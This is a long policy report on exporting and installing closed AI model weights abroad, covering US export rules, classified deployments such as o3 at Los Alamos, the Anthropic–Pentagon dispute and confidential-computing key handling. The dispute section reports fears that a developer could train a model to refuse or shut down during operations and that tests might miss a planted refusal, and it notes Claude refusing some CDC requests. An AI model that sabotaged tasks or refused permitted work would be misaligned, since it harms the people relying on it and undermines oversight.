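A vendor that agrees to install a closed model in another country also needs its own government to allow it. As of December 2026, no American rule mentions model weights by name, so an American vendor can probably ship them to most friendly countries without a licence. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. It also regulates the chips more closely than the model that runs on them.

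### How export control applies to a model

The Export Administration Regulations cover American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In the plainest sense, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export moves an American item from one foreign country to another, as when a vendor copies weights from its data centre in Sweden to a ministry in Finland. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country, so a health ministry that gives its copy to the army may be making one. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

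Many exports need no licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that determines which countries an exporter needs a licence for. An item not on the list can go to most countries without a licence, unless the destination is embargoed, the buyer is blacklisted, or the item is for certain military or weapons uses.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), these letters usually target sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers, and a public rule often follows. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered every foreign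 national in the world, which was unprecedented.

### The rule that named weights

For almost two years, the Commerce Control List had an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it through the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm King & Spalding summarised it as a worldwide licence requirement for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on advanced chips made with American technology.

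An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of that speed during training, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

In May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. Many accounts date the end of the rule to that month, but a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips also removed ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's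 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The gap matters to anyone who received a closed model between those dates, which may include the early customers for air-gapped Gemini. Vendors usually keep their training figures secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given Gemini model was above the threshold or whether one of the rule's exceptions applied. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that the government has five years to bring a case over an export. It also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, use or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. Prosecution seems unlikely because Commerce publicly promised not to enforce the rule, but a customer with a copy from that period should still ask the vendor to confirm in writing why the delivery was lawful.

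#### How the threshold has aged

The rule might not have covered most of Anthropic's recent models even if BIS had enforced it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better training methods had produced much of the improvement that the rule's drafters expected to require more computing.

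Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that alarmed the government in June, may be exceptions. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that both could have exceeded the threshold even if Anthropic's statement is true. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models. The old threshold might therefore have required a licence to export those two but not slightly weaker Claude models.

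Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has proposed 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers. That proposal concerns AI regulation in general, not exports specifically, but a future export rule could easily use the same number. A customer negotiating for a model below the old threshold may therefore find that it exceeds a new one.

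### What covers a shipment today

Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, no entry on the Commerce Control List is written specifically for model weights. The general restrictions on destinations, buyers and uses still apply, and so would any restrictions in a letter to the vendor. Commerce has lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but can restore them. A vendor could therefore probably send either model to a Japanese or German ministry today without a licence, but might need one next week.

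The server is subject to separate rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to the countries already covered. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires, which matters when searching the text.) Vendors have been selling sovereign AI in several of these five countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

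BIS exempted chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, if the exporter reports the shipment. This favours a vendor's own data centre over a local copy. Google can add chips to its Brazilian region under the exemption, but a Brazilian ministry that buys the same server will need its supplier to obtain a licence. Where Google supplies the hardware for an air-gapped site, the need for a licence may depend on whether Commerce treats Google or the customer as the end user. The buyer should settle this before signing, because a refused licence for the server stops the project even if the weights can be exported.

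The rule also requires a licence when chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million on a scale that BIS calls total processing performance. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 would reach it. A ministry's single server is far below the threshold, but a ministry that rents space in a commercial data centre could be affected by the computing its landlord sells to other tenants.

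BIS can also use chip licences to control weights. When it eased its review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, it attached conditions, including a limit on who may receive model weights trained on those chips (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). BIS could add a similar condition, covering an installed American model, to the licence for a server in Singapore or Brazil. The customer would then have agreed to a restriction on the weights that isn't in any general rule.

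### Whether remote use is an export

Until June 2026, most users of American software abroad had no reason to think about export licences. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the regulations, and it took a similar view of hosted software in several advisory opinions. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that sending code abroad or offering it there for download was an export, but letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not, so long as the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position for large data centres with Chinese customers but does not reverse it.

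The June letter was hard to reconcile with this, because it required a licence for any release of the models to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that typing a question and reading the answer does not release the model to the user, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that a merely theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release.

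The essay suggests that Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, giving access starts to look like a slow way of handing over the model. But the rules on deemed exports already deal with a similar case. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to something like the source code.

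Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would give Commerce an argument against particular dangerous answers, but a weak one for banning all foreign use, since most answers have nothing to do with weapons and the letter named the two models, not their answers. The House of Representatives seems to have shared the doubt about existing law, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote use.

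Most of this uncertainty disappears for weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Sending an item out of the United States is an export whether or not anyone abroad can read it. A vendor could reasonably answer a claim of release by arguing that a sealed machine reveals nothing to the customer who owns it, but the shipment would still be an export.

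One objection to the June letter would also apply to a shipment of weights. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard essay finds this an odd basis for restricting everyone else, and it would be just as odd a basis for stopping a delivery to a Danish hospital authority. Commerce also cited a provision of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology, which looks more suitable. A vendor could challenge the choice of legal authority in court, but its customer would have to wait for the judgment before receiving the model.

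Taking physical custody of the weights brings a customer abroad more firmly under American law at the moment of delivery. Sending the file is an export, which gives the government a clear legal opportunity to refuse it or set terms, whereas a customer who uses the model over the internet can argue that no export takes place.

### What an order can do after delivery

The US government has less control over a model once the weights are abroad. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that this control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest after the technology has spread. The article contrasts hosted AI with a fighter aircraft, which changes little after delivery. An air-gapped copy is more like the aircraft, because the buyer keeps what it has but depends on the seller for parts and improvements.

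American law still applies to the copy once it is abroad, through the rules on re-export and in-country transfer and separate powers over what Americans do abroad. The table covers the case where the delivery was lawful and a later order applies to the model, its software and its hardware.

| What the customer wants to do | How the order could forbid it | Whose refusal would stop it |
|---|---|---|
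| Keep running the model for the same users and purpose | With difficulty: nothing has moved, so Commerce would need a condition in an earlier licence or a broad reading of "release" | Nobody's, if the machine needs nothing from outside |
| Install a new version | As a new export | The vendor's |
| Get help with a fault | As a release of technology, or as a restricted activity by an American | The vendor's engineers' |
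| Replace a failed chip | As an export or re-export of hardware | The supplier's |
| Lend the copy to another ministry | As an in-country transfer | The customer's own |
| Send a copy to an ally | As a re-export | The customer's own |

The argument over remote use also applies to the first row. If Commerce were right that access to a model amounts to release, a host ministry that let a contractor from a third country use its copy might be releasing American technology to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find out which foreign nationals could access the models, including indirectly through other software. A ministry with a local copy would need the same information, especially if its administrators are not citizens of the host state.

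No order can delete a file from a disconnected machine or stop its chips. Commerce can punish people within its reach, and it can make the vendor stop cooperating, which is enough to shut down a model that depends on the vendor's keys or checks.

The closest precedents involve chips, and they suggest that Washington would rather restrict future deliveries than recall past ones. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips, many of which might already have arrived. Under guidance from BIS (2026), genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their ongoing activity. The guidance did not cut off servicing either, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

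BIS was stricter in November. It gave data centres that already provided significant computing to Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". It also required a licence for any later change of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. A customer that keeps to its original purpose is therefore in a better position than one that finds new uses for its copy of the weights during a crisis.

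### Whether American policy provides for copies abroad

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can then support those it selects. The order lists "AI models and systems" but does not specify whether the buyer gets weights or only access. It also requires every package to comply with export controls. Selection could bring financing and diplomatic help, but it would not by itself give a customer the right to a copy of the weights or protect that copy against a later order.

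The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (February 2026), a think-tank plan, recommends concentrating such help on treaty allies and on swing states in the Global South. Its executive summary calls for diplomacy to "address sovereignty concerns" but does not mention weights held abroad. There is some reason to expect resistance to holding weights abroad, given the plan's purpose. The plan aims for lasting integration with American suppliers before China can offer an alternative, and it warns against selling chips to sovereignty projects that are unlikely to succeed. An official who shared those aims would find a local copy acceptable if the customer kept buying updates, but much less attractive if the customer meant to use it to stop relying on American suppliers.

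The strongest commercial argument for allowing copies is that an ally that cannot hold an American model may settle for a French or Chinese one. The main objection is that a government cannot take back a copy if the ally's security proves weak or its politics change. The Chicago Policy Review article proposes a bargain for allies that would treat hosted access and transfers of weights separately. Allies would learn in advance when Washington could restrict access and would get protection against sudden withdrawal. In return, they would accept common security standards, incident reporting, checks on users and limits on passing the technology on. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend negotiated access guarantees and national control over the machines that run the models.

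No such framework exists. In March, BIS withdrew the replacement rule, which was meant to offer a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad securely, and the November rule removed the old control on weights without replacing it with a procedure. This is convenient for a vendor shipping today, but a licence requirement with published criteria might have been better for a buyer planning ten years ahead, because the buyer could have met the criteria and had a government document to prove it.

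### What the host state could do

A host government has legal powers over machines on its territory, and in many countries these include requisitioning property in an emergency. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Losing a model that ran hospital admissions or the power grid might qualify, though losing a chatbot probably would not.

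Seizing a sealed server is of limited use to a host government that can't decrypt the weights on it, and the government cannot compel engineers in California to unlock them. It could order the vendor's local subsidiary or a national partner to do so, but they may not have the keys. A compulsory patent licence, which some governments use to obtain medicines, would not help much either, because vendors protect weights mainly by keeping them secret.

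The host could also forbid companies on its territory to obey the American order. The European Union has had such a law since 1996, the blocking statute, which covers certain American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. But when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in America. A bank with a New York branch would probably make the same choice about an AI model. A host government has a much better chance of success if it simply tells its own staff to keep using an installed copy, because a ministry or an army has no American branch.

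A Dutch case shows how the home state might respond to a more forceful measure. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers warned of shortages, and the minister suspended the order in November. The Netherlands had legal authority over the company but still depended on a factory in China. A government that seized an American model would likewise depend on the United States for the next model, new chips and much other software.

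Washington has not published penalties for seizing a model, but the November rule lists what it may do to countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls: restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences for chips, downgrade their status in the export control system, and blacklist the companies involved. Some of these measures would cost a country far more than the model was worth. Vendors would also have good reason never to install another copy there. Seizure makes sense only if the host has already lost access, does not expect it back, and can run the model itself. A seizure during the nineteen days without Fable 5 would have caused a dispute that long outlasted the interruption.

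### Questions to settle before delivery

A buyer should have written answers to these before paying for an installation:

- **How has the vendor classified the weights, the inference software and the server?** Each may fall under a different rule. The vendor can ask BIS for a formal classification or an advisory opinion, which is worth more than its own lawyer's view.
- **Does any part need a licence, and what conditions come with it?** The buyer needs to see the conditions themselves, since they may restrict use of the model years later. It should also check whether the licence covers spare chips.
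- **Who is the end user, and for what purpose?** If the papers name one department, sharing the copy with another may need new permission. It is easier to name every likely user at the start than to add one after relations have soured.
- **From which country will the files come?** A copy that arrives from a data centre in a third country is a re-export, and that country may have export rules of its own.
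- **Which nationalities will the administrators have?** The vendor should state whether any of them will be able to read the weights, since that would be the clearest case of a release.
- **What happens if an order arrives while the equipment is in transit?** The November rule spared some shipments already on their way for 30 days, but only on conditions, and a letter to one company need not spare any. Until the installation works on site, the buyer should assume that it can still be stopped.
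- **Would the host government order continued use?** The ministry that would give the order should decide this in advance with its lawyers and diplomats, and find out whether the people who run the machine would be personally exposed to American penalties.

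## Installing a closed model on a classified network

Once the vendor has permission, someone has to move the weights onto a machine with no connection to the vendor. Governments have the most practice at this because they already isolate their secret networks. The best-documented transfer took place at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. A later dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much a vendor can interfere with a model after installing it.

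### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) commits the company to providing "o1 or another o-series model" and to working with Microsoft on the installation. The agreement named a family of models instead of a single version, so the laboratory could take the newer o3 when it came out that spring.

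The weights arrived in May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report from the laboratory, describes an OpenAI representative bringing them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. The supercomputer, Venado, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Los Alamos shares it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, whose scientists type questions at their desks much as the public does with ChatGPT. The planned uses include studying how plutonium ages. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

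Sources differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Vox puts the move in August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in January that the machine would move, and its *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) reported on 15 May that it was moving. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved "earlier this year". The move was most likely under way in May and finished during the summer. Vox's date is probably either when weapons research began on the machine or the date of the laboratory's announcement.

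OpenAI may therefore have delivered the weights before Venado held any nuclear secrets. Vox reports that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science. If the weights arrived that early, the guards were protecting OpenAI's property, not the government's. Engineers can also fix a faulty installation more easily before a machine joins a classified network.

The move cut off unclassified research projects that had been using Venado, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. Also, o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the laboratory announced the move, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August.

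OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use the model. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in their nuclear security work, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. The announcements do not state how long the laboratory may keep o3, or whether it could continue using it if OpenAI objected.

### The steps of a transfer

The public accounts of Los Alamos give little detail about what happened after the briefcases arrived, so the steps below are based on the usual practice for bringing files onto an isolated network and on court evidence about how the Pentagon tests Claude.

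**Custody.** The vendor copies the weights onto encrypted drives, puts numbered seals on the cases and starts a log that each person signs when taking or handing over a case. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, requires agencies to track storage media in transit and let only authorised people handle them. A missing signature or a wrong seal number could mean that someone has copied the weights, which is what the vendor fears most, or replaced them, which is the customer's main fear. Carrying a second copy is sensible in case a drive fails, which may be why OpenAI brought more than one briefcase.

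**Checking the files.** The customer then computes a hash of each file and compares it with the vendor's list to confirm that the files are the ones the vendor sent. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. At 500 megabytes a second, a 1.5-terabyte model takes about 50 minutes to check.

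The vendor's list of file hashes has to travel separately from the drives or carry the vendor's digital signature, because a thief who could replace the files could also replace a list packed with them. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the vendor made the list, but not whether the vendor built something unwanted into the model, a concern that later became the Pentagon's main argument against Anthropic.

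**Loading.** Staff scan the files for malware on a separate machine before passing them into the network. Some older file formats for weights can run hidden code when opened, so the customer should ask for one that stores only data, such as safetensors. The inference software is a program, so it needs its own security review whichever format the weights use.

A drive that has been connected to a classified system normally counts as classified itself. The site keeps or destroys it and gives the vendor a certificate. Error logs can't leave freely either. If the model fails, the vendor's engineer needs a clearance to see what went wrong, or has to work from a summary that security staff have approved.

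**Acceptance tests.** Installers can quickly test a new installation by giving it a fixed set of prompts, with random variation turned off, and comparing its answers with ones the vendor recorded on its own machines. Small differences in the answers are normal when the machines use different types of chip. Garbled or clearly worse answers suggest a damaged file or a wrong setting.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test the security of each new model before it goes into use. They also give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with human ones. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

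The prompts need to cover the customer's own sensitive subjects. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A customer who discovered the same fault after a cutoff could not have it fixed.

**Later versions.** Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than patching it, so the customer has to repeat the whole procedure, from the custody log to the acceptance tests. The customer should keep the old version running until the new one has passed, and store it afterwards in case a fault appears. Isolation also limits a vendor's ability to fix bugs or harmful behaviour after installation, as DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* points out.

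### Classified clouds

Many agencies rent space in a classified cloud instead of running a model on their own supercomputer. A cloud company owns the machines, and its security-cleared staff operate them on an isolated network. The agency controls who can log in and what data they can use, but the weights are on the company's machines.

Amazon opened its first classified cloud region for the CIA in 2014 and now runs separate regions for secret and top-secret work. Microsoft has equivalents, and in May 2024 it told Bloomberg that it had installed GPT-4 on its top-secret cloud after 18 months of work. The model could read an agency's files but did not learn from them, which kept one user's secrets out of another's answers. Claude reached classified networks later that year through the data company Palantir, whose platform runs on Amazon's cloud. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions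 with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on these networks. This can be reconciled with the earlier date for GPT-4 because Microsoft, not OpenAI, installed that model.

A private section of an ordinary cloud is a weaker arrangement. In May 2024 Sandia set up its own copy of ChatGPT in what Sandia Lab News called a "box" on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but only for unclassified questions.

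Two American allies have made similar agreements with Amazon. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Amazon would host secret material in Britain for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and for MI5 and MI6. In July 2024, Australia announced a top-secret cloud with Amazon at a cost of at least A$2 billion. There appears to be no public information on which closed models, if any, run on either system.

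If Washington ordered Amazon to stop operating one of these clouds, an installed model might keep working as long as the local staff kept the machines running. Those staff would have to choose between their employer and the host government. An ally that wants to keep using the model should therefore find out whether its own officials could take over the site, and practise doing so.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

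American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible.

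On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, even though the supply chain label would imply that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use.

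Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that Hegseth made the formal designation in early March under two laws, and that each had to be challenged in a different court.

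In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court upheld that designation two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

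*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on federal use and the order to contractors. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

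### What the courts heard about a kill switch

The government began by arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote on 2 March that Anthropic might try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. In a declaration to the California court on 17 March, he called this "reasonably likely".

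Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company had never been able to stop Claude or change how it worked on military systems, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block anything. In April, the company also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

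The government then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that the department feared Anthropic would secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it, and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the installed models, and noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss a tampered version.

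The government and its contractors controlled the systems and had a strong motive to show that Anthropic had a kill switch, but they produced no evidence that the company could access them. This strongly supports Anthropic's denial, even though the company had an obvious interest in making it. The evidence doesn't cover the cloud companies, which could turn off the machines they run.

The appeals court accepted the government's fear about the design of future models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried about overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during operations. Both could happen without a remote switch, because a developer's training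 can cause a model to refuse a task.

How serious this danger is depends on how good the tests are. They can cover only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used, so they might miss a planted refusal. But the same is true of any model whose training the customer did not supervise, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

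### What a foreign customer can learn from these cases

Anthropic would probably have no access to a model installed abroad either, as long as the customer's machine doesn't need a key or a licence check from outside. The limits on use that caused the dispute were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

A foreign government has, if anything, more reason than the Pentagon to worry about new versions. The Pentagon feared that a vendor would act on its own views, but a foreign customer also has to consider what the US government might ask the vendor to do. Nothing in these cases suggests that an American company has delivered a deliberately weakened model to an ally. Customers could still take the simple precaution of comparing file hashes with each other. If ministries in three countries have identical files, the vendor has not singled out one of them. The comparison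 fails if the vendor encrypts or marks each copy differently, so customers would have to ask for a hash of the original weights.

The American government could threaten to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. A foreign government has no comparable power over an American developer. It also can't count on the developer to defy Washington on its behalf, even if the developer has resisted other American orders. By June 2026 Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court for three months, yet it took Fable 5 offline within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter.

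Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can use it on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policies or finances. This is largely true of the open-weight models Grogan is writing about, but the holder of a closed model may still need keys, repairs and new versions from the vendor. The Pentagon can pressure an American vendor to provide them, while a foreign ministry has to secure as much as it can before a cutoff.

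OpenAI could send researchers with American clearances to advise Los Alamos, but a foreign defence ministry would have to either admit American engineers to a secret site or train its own staff to install and repair the model. Training local staff takes longer, but they would still be available if the Americans had to leave.

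## Keeping the weights locked on hardware the customer holds

OpenAI could rely on guards, security clearances and American law to protect its weights at Los Alamos. A vendor that installs a model in a foreign ministry or bank has much less protection. If the customer's administrators could read the weight files, one of them could copy the whole model onto a portable drive in about an hour, and the vendor might never find out. Winning a lawsuit would not undo the leak. Vendors therefore prefer to install their best models on machines that hide the weights from the machine's owner.

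### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and in transit, but they must be decrypted before the chips can use them to answer a question. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats this as the basic difficulty. The paper judges mathematical methods for calculating on encrypted numbers too immature for models of this size. *OpenPcc* (2026) still called cryptographic methods impractical for large language models.

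Confidential computing keeps the weights readable only inside a protected part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment. Even the machine's operating system can't read the memory there, the usual debugging tools don't work, and the hardware can sign a statement of what software is running.

The paper describes three parties who distrust one another: the model owner, the data owner, and the company that runs the machines. When the model runs on site, the customer usually owns the data and runs the machines, so the vendor is protecting the weights from its own customer. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* points out that the features that protect the weights also shield the customer's prompts. NVIDIA says on-premises Gemini is possible because its Blackwell chips combine speed with confidential computing.

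### From encrypted file to running model

A sealed model starts roughly as follows, though products differ in detail. The steps come mainly from the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The vendor encrypts the weights before they leave its premises. It commonly uses two layers, with one key for the weights and a second key that encrypts the first. A key is typically only 32 bytes long, so the vendor can change the outer layer without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights. The encrypted file can then sit on ordinary drives.
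2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a software computer inside the real one, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key it never discloses. As the software loads, the hardware computes hashes of it, called measurements.
3. A program inside the virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurements and the public key.
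4. A key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those the vendor has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the public key and sends it back. Anyone who intercepts the message can't use it, because the private key exists only in the protected memory.
5. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted channel.
6. The model answers prompts from the local network. The program must have no function that would send out the weights.
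7. When the power fails, the readable weights and their key disappear from memory. The encrypted file stays on the drives, if the product keeps one there, and the server has to start again from the second step.

The AI chips need their own protection because they hold the decrypted weights while the model runs. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt the data it exchanges with the processor and attest to its own state. A server can also attach an unprotected AI chip to a protected processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure. According to SiliconANGLE, air-gapped Gemini uses confidential computing on both the processors and the AI chips. Large models also need several AI chips that constantly exchange data, and the design paper does not cover the security of the links between them. Nvidia advertises link encryption as a feature of its Blackwell chips, so a vendor may refuse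 to install its newest model on a customer's older servers even if they have enough memory.

#### The chip maker's part

An attestation is useless unless the key server can verify that a genuine chip signed it. For Intel processors, a certificate from Intel proves this. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes the online service that issues these certificates and lists the ones Intel has revoked. A customer of connected Gemini has to open an account with this service, give Google Cloud the access keys, and configure its firewall so that the Gemini server can reach Intel as well as Google. The model therefore depends on a second American company, which a US government order would also bind.

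An isolated server can't contact Intel, but it may not have to, because an Intel installation guide explains how to set up a caching service that stores the certificates on a local machine. The stored copies get older, however, and each of Intel's revocation lists has a date by which a newer one is due. The customer should find out whether its key server would still accept the stored copies a year after the last update.

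#### What the customer can inspect

The program that loads the weights contains no secrets, so the vendor can let the customer examine it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that every party should be able to audit the source code and build the program independently, to check that the vendor's version matches the source. Their concern is data leaks, but a customer worried about a cutoff would also want to check the code for an expiry date or any request sent to the vendor.

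According to Google's firewall instructions, the connected server contacts Google for several things besides attestation: management, model downloads, the time of day and a "recitation check", which presumably looks for answers that repeat copyrighted text. An air-gapped version must do without each of these others or provide it on site.

### Where the key comes from after a restart

Once a sealed model is running, its key is in memory and doesn't need to be fetched again. A cutoff therefore has no effect until the server restarts, unless the product requires regular contact with the vendor, as connected Gemini does.

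Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how long that might be. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about one for every 2,100 days of running a single chip. At that rate, a server with eight chips would be interrupted about once every nine months. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because answering questions strains hardware differently than training does. Some of Meta's interruptions also came from software and networks, and not all of them would force a restart.

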